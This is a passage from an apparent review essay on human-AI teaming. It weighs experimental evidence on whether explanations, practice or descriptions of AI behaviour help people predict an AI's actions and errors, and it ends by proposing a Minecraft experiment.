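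The mazes are an unusually favourable case because anyone who follows a complete path to the exit without hitting a wall knows that the AI is right. A SHAP chart doesn't let people verify the AI's answer in this way. The path also explains the maze rather than the AI, so someone could catch every error without learning when the AI is likely to make another.

Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful even if people can't check it. A warning that the AI is unreliable doesn't prove whether it is right or wrong in a particular case, but it may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge. It also comes closer to improving their mental model of the system, which should include the system's limits.

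### Whether the argument extends to teammates

Most of this evidence concerns AI advisers. Chromik et al. and Schuff et al. asked people to predict an AI's behavior, but not to coordinate with it. In the other experiments, people decided whether to accept an AI's answers one at a time and had no other task.

Persuasion would cause the same trouble with a teammate only if explanations made people watch the teammate less. In the Minecraft game, the builder might be persuaded by a neat reason for mining stone and stop looking at the chest. None of these experiments measured how closely people monitor an AI.

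Working with a teammate might also correct the illusion faster. Chromik and colleagues' online participants lowered their ratings sharply once they saw how often they had been wrong, and a builder gets similar evidence whenever the expected stone fails to arrive. But this evidence helps only if the builder made a prediction and notices that it failed. Schuff and colleagues' participants saw an inconsistent program's decisions and still felt just as able to predict it.

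The argument about the effort of checking applies to a teammate only if the person can check its reasons before it acts, and with less effort than repairing a mistake would take. The partner's reason for mining may be out of date by the time the builder has read it, whereas a maze doesn't change while someone traces the path.

The decision-theoretic account may be more favorable to explanations in a team. Guo and colleagues' proof assumes that the person can see everything the AI uses, but the builder cannot see the partner's guess about what the builder is doing, so an explanation that reveals this guess provides new information. The builder also needs to know about the AI itself, not just about the world. In a separate demonstration, Guo and colleagues tested a question about a model itself, namely whether it had been trained on toxic comments. Explanations based on the model's internal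 features contained nearly all the information needed to answer it. They improved accuracy by up to four percentage points, although a language model stood in for the human judge.

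## The view that predictable behaviour and practice matter more than explanations

People often learn to predict a partner without any explanation, by watching it act and checking their guesses. Some researchers think that people learn about AI systems mainly in this way too. On their view, a designer who wants operators to understand an AI should make its behaviour easy to learn and give them time to practise with it. In the Minecraft game, that might mean giving the partner a rule that builders would soon notice, such as fetching stone whenever the walls are going up, rather than improving the display of its decision trees.

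A program's behaviour can be easy to learn even if the program is very complicated. Most people could predict whether a large language model would class a post as political without knowing how the model uses its billions of learned values. They can do this because the model's answers match a concept they already have.

### Predicting 25 algorithms from examples

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, turned this idea into a theory and tested it on algorithms that rank social media posts. They argue that a person who forms a mental model has to notice what the system responds to, combine it into a usable idea, and apply that idea to new cases. Each step depends on a different property of the algorithm:

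- An algorithm is available if the concept behind it comes readily to mind in that setting. On social media, the number of likes does and the number of commas doesn't.
- It is compact if people can treat its behaviour as a single concept. Several features can still be compact if people already group them together, as expert chess players do with familiar arrangements of pieces.
- It is aligned if the person and the algorithm apply the concept in the same way. A toxicity ranking is poorly aligned if it makes many mistakes, or if the person disagrees with it about what counts as toxic. (The word has nothing to do here with whether an AI has good goals.)

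According to the theory, people can predict an algorithm accurately if and only if it has all three properties.

The researchers recruited 1,250 people online and assigned about 50 to each of 25 algorithms. Participants had to study a feed of political posts from Twitter/X for at least a minute, with the algorithm's high-ranked posts at the top and its low-ranked posts at the bottom. Nobody told them how the algorithm worked. They then practised on ten pairs of posts, predicting which one the algorithm would rank higher and finding out whether they were right. The test had 30 more pairs, on which guessing would score 50%, and gave no feedback.

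Five of the algorithms give an idea of the range:

| Algorithm | What it ranks highest | Available | Compact | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe toxicity | The most toxic posts, as rated by a deep-learning system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commas | Posts in which commas make up most of the punctuation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split quality | Well-written or badly written posts, depending on the number of likes | Yes | No | Yes |
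| Noisy likes | The most-liked posts, with some rankings swapped at random | Yes | Yes | No |
| Caring and punctuation | Posts with a high total of an unreliable "caring" score and the share of commas | No | No | No |

People predicted correctly 85% of the time on average with the five algorithms that met all three criteria, and 54% with the other 20. The lowest accuracy among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the others was 61.6%. Meeting only one or two of the criteria gave no significant advantage. People could predict the rankings when an algorithm used a language model's judgement of writing quality, but did little better than guessing when the algorithm counted first-person pronouns.

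People whose description of the algorithm fully matched the real one got 97.5% of the pairs right, so the rule was easy to apply once found. But only 133 people described the rule fully or nearly so, and 125 of them were among the 250 or so who had a qualifying algorithm. The others tended to fall back on familiar ideas. When the ranking did not use likes, replies and similar counts, 44% of people thought that it did.

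Feedback did not always correct such mistakes. More than 50 people responded to wrong answers in the practice round by adding another factor to their theory. One person started with the time of posting, then added replies and retweets, then political content, but never settled how these combined, which made the theory hard to disprove or use.

### How well the three criteria hold up

The gap between the two groups of algorithms is very unlikely to be luck. If the criteria made no difference, the chance that those five would be the five easiest of the 25 to predict is about 1 in 53,000. However, the researchers picked the algorithms and decided which criteria each one met. They counted achievement as an available concept, for example, because people often discuss how social media rewards posts about success. They suggest ways to measure the criteria, such as asking people to list the rules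 they would expect, but did not use these measures to classify the algorithms. They also chose clear cases and acknowledge that some are contrived. A platform is unlikely to rank posts by the proportion of odd digits in their like and view counts, for instance. Many real algorithms fall in between, and the theory sets no threshold for compactness.

The claim that the criteria are sufficient rests on five algorithms and a fairly easy test. Each pair had one post from the top eighth of the ranking and one from the bottom eighth. Someone who realises that an algorithm favours factual posts could do well on such pairs but still not know which of two fairly factual posts would rank higher.

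The claim that they are necessary is harder to defend, because some people predicted well from a wrong theory. About 8% of participants scored at least 80% with a theory that had little or nothing to do with the real rule. One participant was right 87% of the time by predicting that the shorter post would rank first, although the algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Her theory worked because length happened to correlate with that ratio in these posts. Such coincidences could also help people predict qualifying algorithms. For example, ranking posts by inoffensiveness would have given the same answer as ranking by writing quality in 85% of pairs.

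An earlier version of the study included an algorithm that divided likes by views. The researchers had classed it as not compact, yet people predicted it significantly better than chance. Popowski and colleagues suspected another coincidence, so they ran a follow-up with posts chosen to break the correlations, and accuracy fell. They left the algorithm out of the final study, partly because of the correlations and partly because a rule with two features was a borderline case. The follow-up makes their explanation credible, but leaving out borderline cases also makes the final results look tidier. An algorithm may have to meet the criteria for people to discover its real rule from examples, but people can evidently predict some algorithms without discovering the rule.

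The result for alignment also follows partly from the study's design, because the researchers made several algorithms unaligned by swapping rankings at random, and nobody can predict random swaps.

Most importantly, no group received an explanation. The experiment therefore shows that people can do without one when an algorithm fits a familiar concept, but not that practice works better than explaining. An explanation might be very effective for a rule like the share of commas, which is easy to apply but hardly anyone thinks of, and one sentence would probably be enough. Popowski and colleagues suggest telling users about an unfamiliar rule to make it available to them.

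### Learning when an AI fails

An operator often needs to predict an AI's mistakes as well as its usual behaviour. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn to do this from experience. They define an AI's error boundary as a function f that is true for inputs the AI gets right and false for those it gets wrong. The person's mental model is a second function, m, that approximates f using only the features the person can see.

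In their online game, objects of different shapes, colours and sizes pass along an assembly line, and an AI called Marvin judges whether each one is defective. Players who accept Marvin's answer gain 4 cents if it is right and lose 16 if it is wrong. They can instead press a button to compute the correct answer, which earns nothing. Accepting therefore pays on average only if Marvin is more than 80% likely to be right. The game randomly selects what makes an object defective, so players can do well only by learning where Marvin fails.

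Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Players earned more when a single description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's mistakes than when they had to learn two, such as "red squares" and "small circles". They generally earned less as the number of visible features increased, because there were more possible patterns to consider.

Players also improved more when Marvin's errors were consistent. In versions where Marvin was wrong about 70%, 85% or all of the objects that fitted the description, but never about any others, the share of players who made the best choice rose as the game went on. The share stayed close to half in another version, where Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't.

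Errors on both sides of the boundary make the pattern harder to see, but the payoffs may also have contributed to this result. Outside the problem group, accepting Marvin's answer normally earned 4 cents. In the last version it earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so even players who knew the pattern had less reason to trust Marvin.

Learning could be slow and expensive even when the pattern of errors was consistent. For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player learned to override it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, learned to override those too, and then made a mistake on another red one. The player realised only then that colour was irrelevant.

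The results probably overstate how well the average person learns, because Bansal and colleagues discarded the worst-performing quarter of players to screen out people who weren't trying. There is also little research to compare them with, as *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI error. Still, the game supports the suggestion that a slightly less accurate AI may produce better team results if its mistakes are easier to anticipate.

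### When an update spoils what people have learned

An operator who has learned where an AI fails can be worse off after an improvement. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) deals with how to update an AI without violating its users' expectations. In this line of research, a new version's compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that it also gets right:

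compatibility = (inputs both versions get right) / (inputs the old version gets right)

Suppose that 20 of every 100 objects in the assembly-line game are small circles, and that the old Marvin is wrong about all of them and right about everything else. A player who has learned this computes the answer for every small circle and accepts Marvin's answer for the other 80 objects. The developers then release a version that is right about 90 objects, but the player carries on as before:

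| Version | Accuracy | Compatibility | Player's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | – | 320 cents |
| New, with all ten errors on small circles | 90% | 100% | 320 cents |
| New, with all ten errors on other objects | 90% | 87.5% | 120 cents |

In the last row, the player accepts 70 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and so earns 280 − 160 = 120 cents. A player who knew about the change could have earned 360 cents.

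Bansal and colleagues report that, in a related study, updates to a more accurate but incompatible AI could hurt team performance. Their remedy is to penalise a new version during training for errors on inputs that the old one got right. Another would be to tell the operator, "Small circles are now fine, but check the large squares," since someone who relies on practice would find this out only after losing some money.

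### Describing what an AI does without saying why

Such a message describes what the AI does but not why. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested these messages, which they call behaviour descriptions, with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some had a simulated AI adviser, and some had both the adviser and the descriptions.

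Each person judged 30 cases. The adviser was right about 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only three of the other ten, which came from two groups it handled badly, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. For these ten, the third set of people saw a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

People with both the adviser and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on the reviews and 0 to 16 points on the birds. They did not do significantly better overall than people who had only the adviser. On satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate alone, neither form of help made a significant difference.

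The descriptions helped most clearly with the woodpeckers. People who saw only the adviser's answers did worse on them than people working alone, but people who also saw the descriptions did not. Cabrera and colleagues also think the descriptions led people to rely more on the adviser in ordinary cases, where it was usually right. Ratings of trust and helpfulness did not change, so the descriptions don't seem to have worked by making the adviser more impressive.

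With the fake reviews, people made surprisingly little use of the descriptions. Anyone who read that the AI was 20% accurate could have chosen the other of the two possible answers and been right 80% of the time, but the descriptions did not significantly improve accuracy on these cases.

The messages appeared beside the cases they described, so people did not have to remember them or recognise when they applied. The experiment is therefore better evidence about timely warnings than about lasting mental models. The method also requires somebody to have already found the AI's weak spots. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) describes a way to automate that step. An algorithm searches for groups of cases where people's expectations of the AI need correcting, and a language model describes each group in words. People learn the resulting rules before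 they start work.

### Getting to know an AI teammate before a mission

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading about an AI teammate with practising alongside it. Sixty people with video game experience took part in a simulated surveillance mission, each flying one aircraft while a rule-based agent flew another. Each team had four minutes to identify as many targets as possible, along with the weapons of hostile targets. To identify a weapon, the team had to risk damage.

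One group first read a six-page document about how the agent made decisions and what it was good and bad at. A second group had a practice round with the agent. A control group learned only how to give it commands. Everyone then flew four missions and answered three questions about what the agent would do in a given situation:

| | Control | Document | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average mission score | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
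| Questions right, out of three | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Does it prefer a distant cluster of targets or one nearby? | 45% | 60% | 47% |
| Will it make detours on the way to an area? | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Will it favour an area with six more targets than the others? | 30% | 45% | 47% |

None of the differences in overall results was significant, which is unsurprising with 20 people in each group and only three questions. But the answers suggest what people can learn by watching. Even the control group had worked with the agent for 16 minutes before the quiz. Most of that group could answer the question about detours, which they had had many chances to see, but only 30% could answer the last question. The agent favoured an area only if it had at least seven more targets than the next, and a player could hardly work out that number during a mission.

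The document described this rule, but fewer than half of the people who read it got the question right. Most participants said the agent's formulas were too complicated to use while playing. Eight of the 20 readers said they needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read.

Both kinds of preparation had a clearer effect on strategy. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to send it after the weapons. People in both prepared groups did this more than the control group, especially in the first two missions. Many of those who had read the document left nearly all the risk to the agent, which made their scores steadier but kept them from the highest ones. The practice group were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, but reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document, structured training and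 free exploration.

Among the people who had read the document or practised, those with experience of AI or machine learning got fewer questions right on average than those without it (1.45 against 2.11). Bowers and colleagues suspect that those with experience expected the agent to behave like other systems they knew.

### What practice leaves out

Practice teaches people about the situations they happen to meet. If a situation comes up once in 100 rounds on average, about 60% of people will not have seen it after 50 rounds (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). Even seeing a situation once or twice may not be enough to reveal a pattern, as the player who struggled with small circles found.

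People's own habits also limit what they can learn about a teammate from practice. One of the two wood-fetching agents described earlier fetches wood only when the stock is low and the human is building, while the other does so when either is true. Suppose a builder always builds when the stock is low and stops to plan when it is full. Both agents will then behave identically, however long the game lasts. The builder will discover the difference only after breaking the habit, perhaps when the wood is urgently needed. One sentence stating the agent's rule at the start would have covered all four combinations of low or full stock and building or planning.

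Popowski and colleagues' follow-up supports this objection, because people's mistaken theories helped them less once the coincidences behind those theories were gone. An operator who has learned to predict an AI in ordinary conditions could be just as unprepared for unusual ones, and would have no warning because their theory had always worked.

Defenders of practice can answer that an explanation also has to be learnable. A rule with too many conditions for people to discover may also have too many for them to remember, and the document about the surveillance agent did not make its formulas usable. Trainers can also stage rare situations. But they can stage only the ones they have thought of, and a list of known failures is limited in the same way. In a situation nobody foresaw, an operator who knows the AI's actual rule can at least try to work out what it will do, provided the rule is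 short enough to recall during a task.

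## Do explanations help people predict what an AI will do?

The three views conflict most directly on whether explanations help people predict what an AI will do. If explanations give people a working model of the AI, people who study explained examples should predict its behaviour in new cases better than people who see the same examples without explanations, and more faithful explanations should help more. If explanations mainly persuade, people should feel they understand the AI better, but their predictions should hardly improve. If people learn mainly by watching and practising, explanations should add little when the AI's behaviour is easy to learn from examples.

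Testing whether explanations help people predict an AI's answers takes some care, because many explanations give the answer away, and a person who reads one while predicting may only be copying. If the AI is usually right, a person can also predict its answers just by solving the task.

### Early tests on text, tables and images

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed a test to avoid both problems. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One AI classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each AI was right on half of the test cases and wrong on the other half, so knowing the true answers did not help participants predict the AI's answers.

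In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the AI's answers and then predicted its answers to new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input with the AI's answer and predicted what the AI would answer for an edited version of that input, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

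The table shows how much accuracy changed after students saw explanations, in percentage points. Every prediction counts once under a type of data and once under a type of test:

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors rules | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes (the most similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
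| A series of edits that changes the answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant, one for LIME on the income data and one for prototypes in the counterfactual test. Chance alone would produce about one significant result. But most of the margins of error were around ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect.

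In one of the failures, the AI had classed a review as positive, and the Anchors explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for this answer. The edited review said "teary" instead, along with other changes, and the AI classed it as negative. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict the AI's answer once the word was gone. An operator who has to tell the AND and OR agents apart from a single explanation has the same problem.

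Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better after explanations they had rated more highly. For example, students rated the combination of all four explanations among the best, although it did not clearly improve their predictions.

Some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the examples, because every student predicted first without explanations and then with them. Colin, Fel and colleagues raised this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) and assigned each participant to only one condition. Their 1,150 online participants studied sets of five images shown with an AI's answers, and after each set they predicted its answers to seven new images. Some saw saliency maps from one of six methods while studying, but nobody saw a map during the test. A control group studied maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and had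 nothing to do with the AI.

There were three tasks. In the first, an AI told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families, which is hard for a non-expert. The third used two kinds of fox that the AI often confused. Accuracy in the final round was as follows:

| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Six saliency methods |
|---|---|---|---|
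| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9% to 84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5% to 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% to 62.6% |

Over the whole session, three of the six methods helped significantly with the huskies and wolves and three with the leaves, but only SmoothGrad did so for both. No method helped significantly with the foxes. The result for huskies and wolves is good evidence that explanations can teach people something they can use later, since people no longer had the maps when they made their predictions. The unrelated maps did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from looking at the images more carefully.

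Colin and colleagues also measured each method's faithfulness by deleting the parts of an image that it marked as most important and recording how far the AI's score fell. The more faithful methods did not help people more, and may have helped slightly less. This is a problem for developers who choose between methods by their faithfulness scores. The result is weaker evidence about faithfulness itself, because the six methods' maps also looked different, and some were simpler to read.

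Colin and colleagues suspect that the fox maps failed because a saliency map shows which part of an image matters but not what about it matters. Someone who sees that the AI used the ears still has to work out whether it used their shape, size or colour. With huskies and wolves, by contrast, a highlighted patch of snow is enough to show what the AI used.

### Explanations on the screen and in memory

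An operator may not be able to keep an explanation in view. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tested how much of an explanation people could still use after it disappeared. Their 340 participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some had a decision tree that imitated the network, some had a list of weights for the attributes, and some had a mixture. The explanation was on the screen in some trials and hidden in others, and participants found out the network's answer each time.

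People predicted 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines correctly when they could see the tree, but only 63.9% of each when it was hidden. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. On wines, people who had to remember the weights did better than people who had to remember the tree (72.3% against 63.9%). The tree was therefore useful as a reference but hard to memorise, even though the smaller version tested only two conditions before reaching an answer.

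These figures do not show how much either explanation helped compared with no explanation, because people in the trials where the explanation was hidden had already seen it in other trials. The figures also cover only fairly capable readers, since Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the display and the explanations.

In a second test, participants had to change one attribute so that the network would give a different answer, as an operator might do to steer an AI. With wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. This seems to be partly because the tree and the network changed their answers at different points. Participants were told to make the smallest possible change, so they could move an attribute just past the tree's threshold without changing the network's answer. The tree agreed with the network on 90%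 of the cases people saw, so even a fairly faithful explanation may be a poor guide to cases near the point where the network's answer changes.

### How faithful an explanation has to be

Testing whether faithfulness matters requires explanations that differ only in faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such explanations using invented data and a simulated AI. Their 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw wavy lines that the AI sorted into Class A or Class B. Each line was a random walk of 200 points, with a peak (Class A) or a valley (Class B) added somewhere along a stretch of 30 points. The random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so the added one was hard to find by eye.

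A heatmap on the line marked the stretch the AI had supposedly used. It showed people where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley, so they could not tell the AI's answer from the heatmap alone. For some groups, the researchers shifted the marked stretch sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the right place. Everyone made 20 practice predictions and learned the AI's answer after each, then made 20 more without feedback. The heatmaps stayed on screen throughout.

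| Faithfulness | People | Average accuracy | Named the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would have scored 50%. Accuracy was significantly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% faithful than when they were 100% faithful. It did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and Baer and colleagues could rule out a drop of ten points or more. They interpret this as evidence of a threshold of faithfulness below which explanations stop helping and making them less faithful changes little.

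The results do not show where the threshold lies. Reducing faithfulness from 100% to 85% led to a loss of 6.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. The true effect of a slightly unfaithful explanation could therefore be nothing, or a larger loss than the 8.1 points between 85% and 70%, which was significant. This gap in the evidence matters because real explanation methods could plausibly differ by this much.

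A simple explanation for the flat part of the pattern is that at 70% faithfulness people were already within five points of guessing, so they had little accuracy left to lose. An easier task might have shown a steadier decline. Since every group had a heatmap, the study also didn't measure how well people would have done with the bare lines. The poorer heatmaps may have been useless, or they may have distracted people from peaks and valleys they would otherwise have noticed.

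The averages hide a split within the group that had fully faithful explanations. Of its 51 members, 23 got at least 80% of the test right. Since the group averaged 69%, the other 28 must have averaged at most about 60%, and many were close to guessing. Nobody scored above 75% in the groups whose explanations were 70% or 55% faithful. Less faithful explanations thus seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

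Baer and colleagues could not explain why so many people failed with a perfect explanation. When asked how the AI worked, 23 people across the four groups described the heatmap, with comments about its "hot areas", but never mentioned the line underneath. They may not have realised that the colours were meant to direct them to the line.

### Predicting, explaining and feeling sure

People who could predict the AI often could not say how it worked. Of the 23 who scored at least 80% with fully faithful explanations, 12 named the rule about peaks and valleys, nine named a wrong pattern and two reported none. Naming the rule but predicting poorly was less common with these explanations, as only two of the 14 people who named it scored below 80%. With 85% faithful explanations, however, nine of the 17 who named it scored below 80%.

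Measurement may explain some of this, since abstract shapes are hard to describe and a passing mention of "peaks" could count as a correct answer. But a person could also have learned which shapes under the heatmap go with which class without forming any general idea of the rule. That is enough to predict the AI while the heatmap is there. The experiment did not test whether people could still predict the AI without it, which would matter to an operator who loses the display.

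People's sense that they understood the AI was also a poor guide to whether they could predict it. With fully faithful explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70% faithfulness 40% still agreed, and at 55% faithfulness 37% did, although hardly anyone in those two groups could predict the AI much better than by guessing. People's ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with their accuracy when the explanations were fully faithful (0.28 to 0.43), but mostly had almost no correlation with it otherwise.

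The persuasion view predicts this kind of misplaced confidence, but the experiment cannot show that the heatmaps caused it, because people with no explanation might have been just as confident. The ratings did fall as the explanations got worse, but much less than they should have.

### Predicting where a translator goes wrong

Explanations might also help people predict an AI's mistakes. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people and a system that translated spoken French into English. For each of 16 short passages, participants saw a question about the content and could hear the French and read the translation. They chose which sentences, if any, to send to a professional translator. A separate program then answered the question from the resulting text.

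In 11 of the passages, a translation error would make the program answer wrongly. Participants earned up to 12 points for a right answer, minus a share for each sentence they sent away. They lost six points for a wrong answer. To score well, they had to send away the sentences with damaging errors and no others.

One group had no explanation. Another saw a transcript of the French as the system had heard it, and a third saw highlights on the parts of the translation that contained errors. Each group had 15 people:

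| | No explanation | Transcript | Marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 64.6% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Average final score | 46.9 | 49.8 | 38.5 |

Highlighting errors raised accuracy by 5.4 points but lowered the score, because people tended to send away any highlighted sentence, even if its error did not affect the answer. Transcripts raised accuracy by 3.4 points and the score by 2.9. All these scores are low compared with the 159 a perfect player would have scored, assuming each passage had four sentences and at most one damaging error.

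The effect of the transcripts depended on how well people knew French:

| Average final score | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Transcript | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Marked errors | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 |

Han and colleagues suggest that fluent speakers were reading the transcript instead of listening carefully to the recording. The gain for intermediate speakers was statistically significant, but each cell of this table contains only four to seven people, so the pattern is tentative.

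The highlights were also an unusual kind of explanation, because they came from a separate quality-checking model that compared the translation with a correct English version. A traveller or doctor using the system would not have that version. The highlights showed where the system had gone wrong but not how it works.

### What the person already knows

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, offer a formal account of why explanations help in some of these settings and not others. (The first author is Chacha Chen, not the Jessie Chen who developed the SAT model.) They separate three things that a person might understand. For an input x, let f(x) be the correct answer and g(x) the AI's answer. The AI's error is then

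z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

Forward simulation tests a person's knowledge of g. Deciding whether to accept the AI's advice calls for knowledge of f or z.

Most explanation methods compute the explanation from the AI alone, so it contains information about how the AI decides. Chen and colleagues prove that such an explanation can help a person predict the AI's answer when that answer is hidden, even if the person knows nothing about the task. Once the answer is visible, the explanation cannot help the person work out the correct answer or whether the AI is wrong, unless the person knows something about the task. As in Guo and colleagues' proof, the explanation adds no information about the correct answer. Chen and colleagues also assume that the AI already gives the best answer it can, so a better one cannot be found in its explanation.

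In one thought experiment, an alien sorts news articles without understanding any human language. An explanation that highlights "basketball" can teach the alien that the AI puts articles containing this string of symbols under sport. The alien can then predict the AI's choice, but unlike a human reader, it doesn't know what basketball is, so it can't tell whether sport is the right category.

According to Chen and colleagues, people can use such knowledge to judge whether the AI relied on something relevant and used it sensibly. Someone who sees that an AI called a hotel review fake because it mentions Chicago may suspect a mistake. Explanations can also teach people about the task. In one set of reviews, "Chicago" really was a sign of a fake, because the fake reviews were about hotels in Chicago and their writers seldom named streets or neighbourhoods.

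Explanations can therefore sometimes work without prior knowledge. Participants in Baer and colleagues' study had no useful knowledge of the subject, yet 23 of the 51 who saw faithful heatmaps learned to predict the AI well. The theorem describes what an ideal reader could learn from an explanation, so it is consistent with their success but doesn't explain why the others failed. People also need more general abilities, such as knowing how to read a heatmap.

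The argument fits the translation results more closely, because that task was about errors. A transcript comes from the translation system and doesn't directly show the correct translation. A person has to know some French to spot a mistake in it, and people with only basic French did not benefit from transcripts. The marked errors came from a comparison with the correct text, so they could help even people who knew no French. Among people with basic French, accuracy was 69% with marked errors, 64% with no explanation and 61% with transcripts. This order is what we would expect from the argument, but with four or five people in each group, it could easily be luck.

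Colin and colleagues' saliency maps required a different kind of knowledge. People could turn a highlighted patch of snow into a rule because they already had the concept of snow, but few probably knew what distinguishes the ears of two foxes. This explanation goes beyond what Chen and colleagues proved, and nobody measured what the participants knew about foxes. But it agrees with Popowski and colleagues' finding that people predict an algorithm best when its behaviour matches a concept they already have.

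Chen and colleagues ran an experiment in which 242 people were shown an AI's answer and explanation and judged from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000. Agreement with the AI rose from 54% to 71% when the labels "age" and "education" were replaced with "feature A" and "feature B". People who can't use their own knowledge apparently tend to follow the AI. But the experiment measured whether people agreed with the AI, not whether they could predict its answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not test their theorems directly.

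### A test for AI teammates

All of this evidence comes from systems that give one answer at a time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used agents that played the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers had trained each agent to pursue one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people tried to identify the goal from four types of explanation, with guessing worth 25%:

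| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Description and chart of the rewards it expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The most useful explanation was a recording of the agent's behaviour, which fits the practice view at least as well as the view that people need reasons. With saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues think people assumed that the agent cared about the same parts of the screen as they would, so prior knowledge can mislead as well as help. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy here too. When people saw a description of the next action, the more confident they were, the less often they were right.

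Written explanations have done better in at least one experiment. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a decision tree to imitate an agent and used a language model to put the relevant branch into words. People who read these explanations predicted the agent's future actions more accurately, but they had trouble noticing when an explanation contained invented facts.

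Neither experiment involved working with the agent. To settle the question for teammates, researchers could run the two-stage experiment suggested earlier, with study or practice first and then teamwork without the explanations. The partner in the Minecraft game could follow the AND rule, fetching wood only when the stock is low and the builder is building. Three groups would each get half an hour to prepare:

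- One group practises with the partner the whole time.
- Another spends ten minutes of it studying the partner's true rule.
- A third spends those ten minutes on a false explanation of the same length and style, which gives the OR rule instead.

Everyone would then build a house. The researchers would pause the game at random moments and ask what the partner will do next and what would make it act differently. They could also ask for its next several actions, as Gyevnar and Towers suggest, since one correct guess shows little about whether someone can follow a plan. Some pauses should come in situations that people rarely meet in practice, such as low stock while the builder is idle. People would also rate how well they could predict the partner.

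If explanations give people a working model of the partner, the group given the true rule should predict best, especially in rare situations, and the group given the false rule should make the specific mistakes the OR rule implies. If explanations mainly persuade, both groups that read one should feel more able to predict the partner than the practice group does, but predict no better. If practice matters more, the group that only practised should predict at least as well as the others, even in situations it has seldom seen.

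If scores vary as much as they did among Baer and colleagues' participants who saw faithful heatmaps, such an experiment would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. Researchers should also record how well each person knows Minecraft beforehand, and repeat the test with a more complicated rule.

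## Do explanations help people who are working alongside the AI?

When people are busy, an explanation has to be more useful to justify the time spent reading it. A builder places no blocks while reading, and the AI partner may have started another job before the builder finishes the explanation. An explanation can therefore improve a person's predictions of the AI and still slow the team down.

Few experiments have tested whether explanations help when a person and an AI act at the same time. Most use either the Minecraft house or a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points for the dishes they serve.

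### Watching the partner in Minecraft

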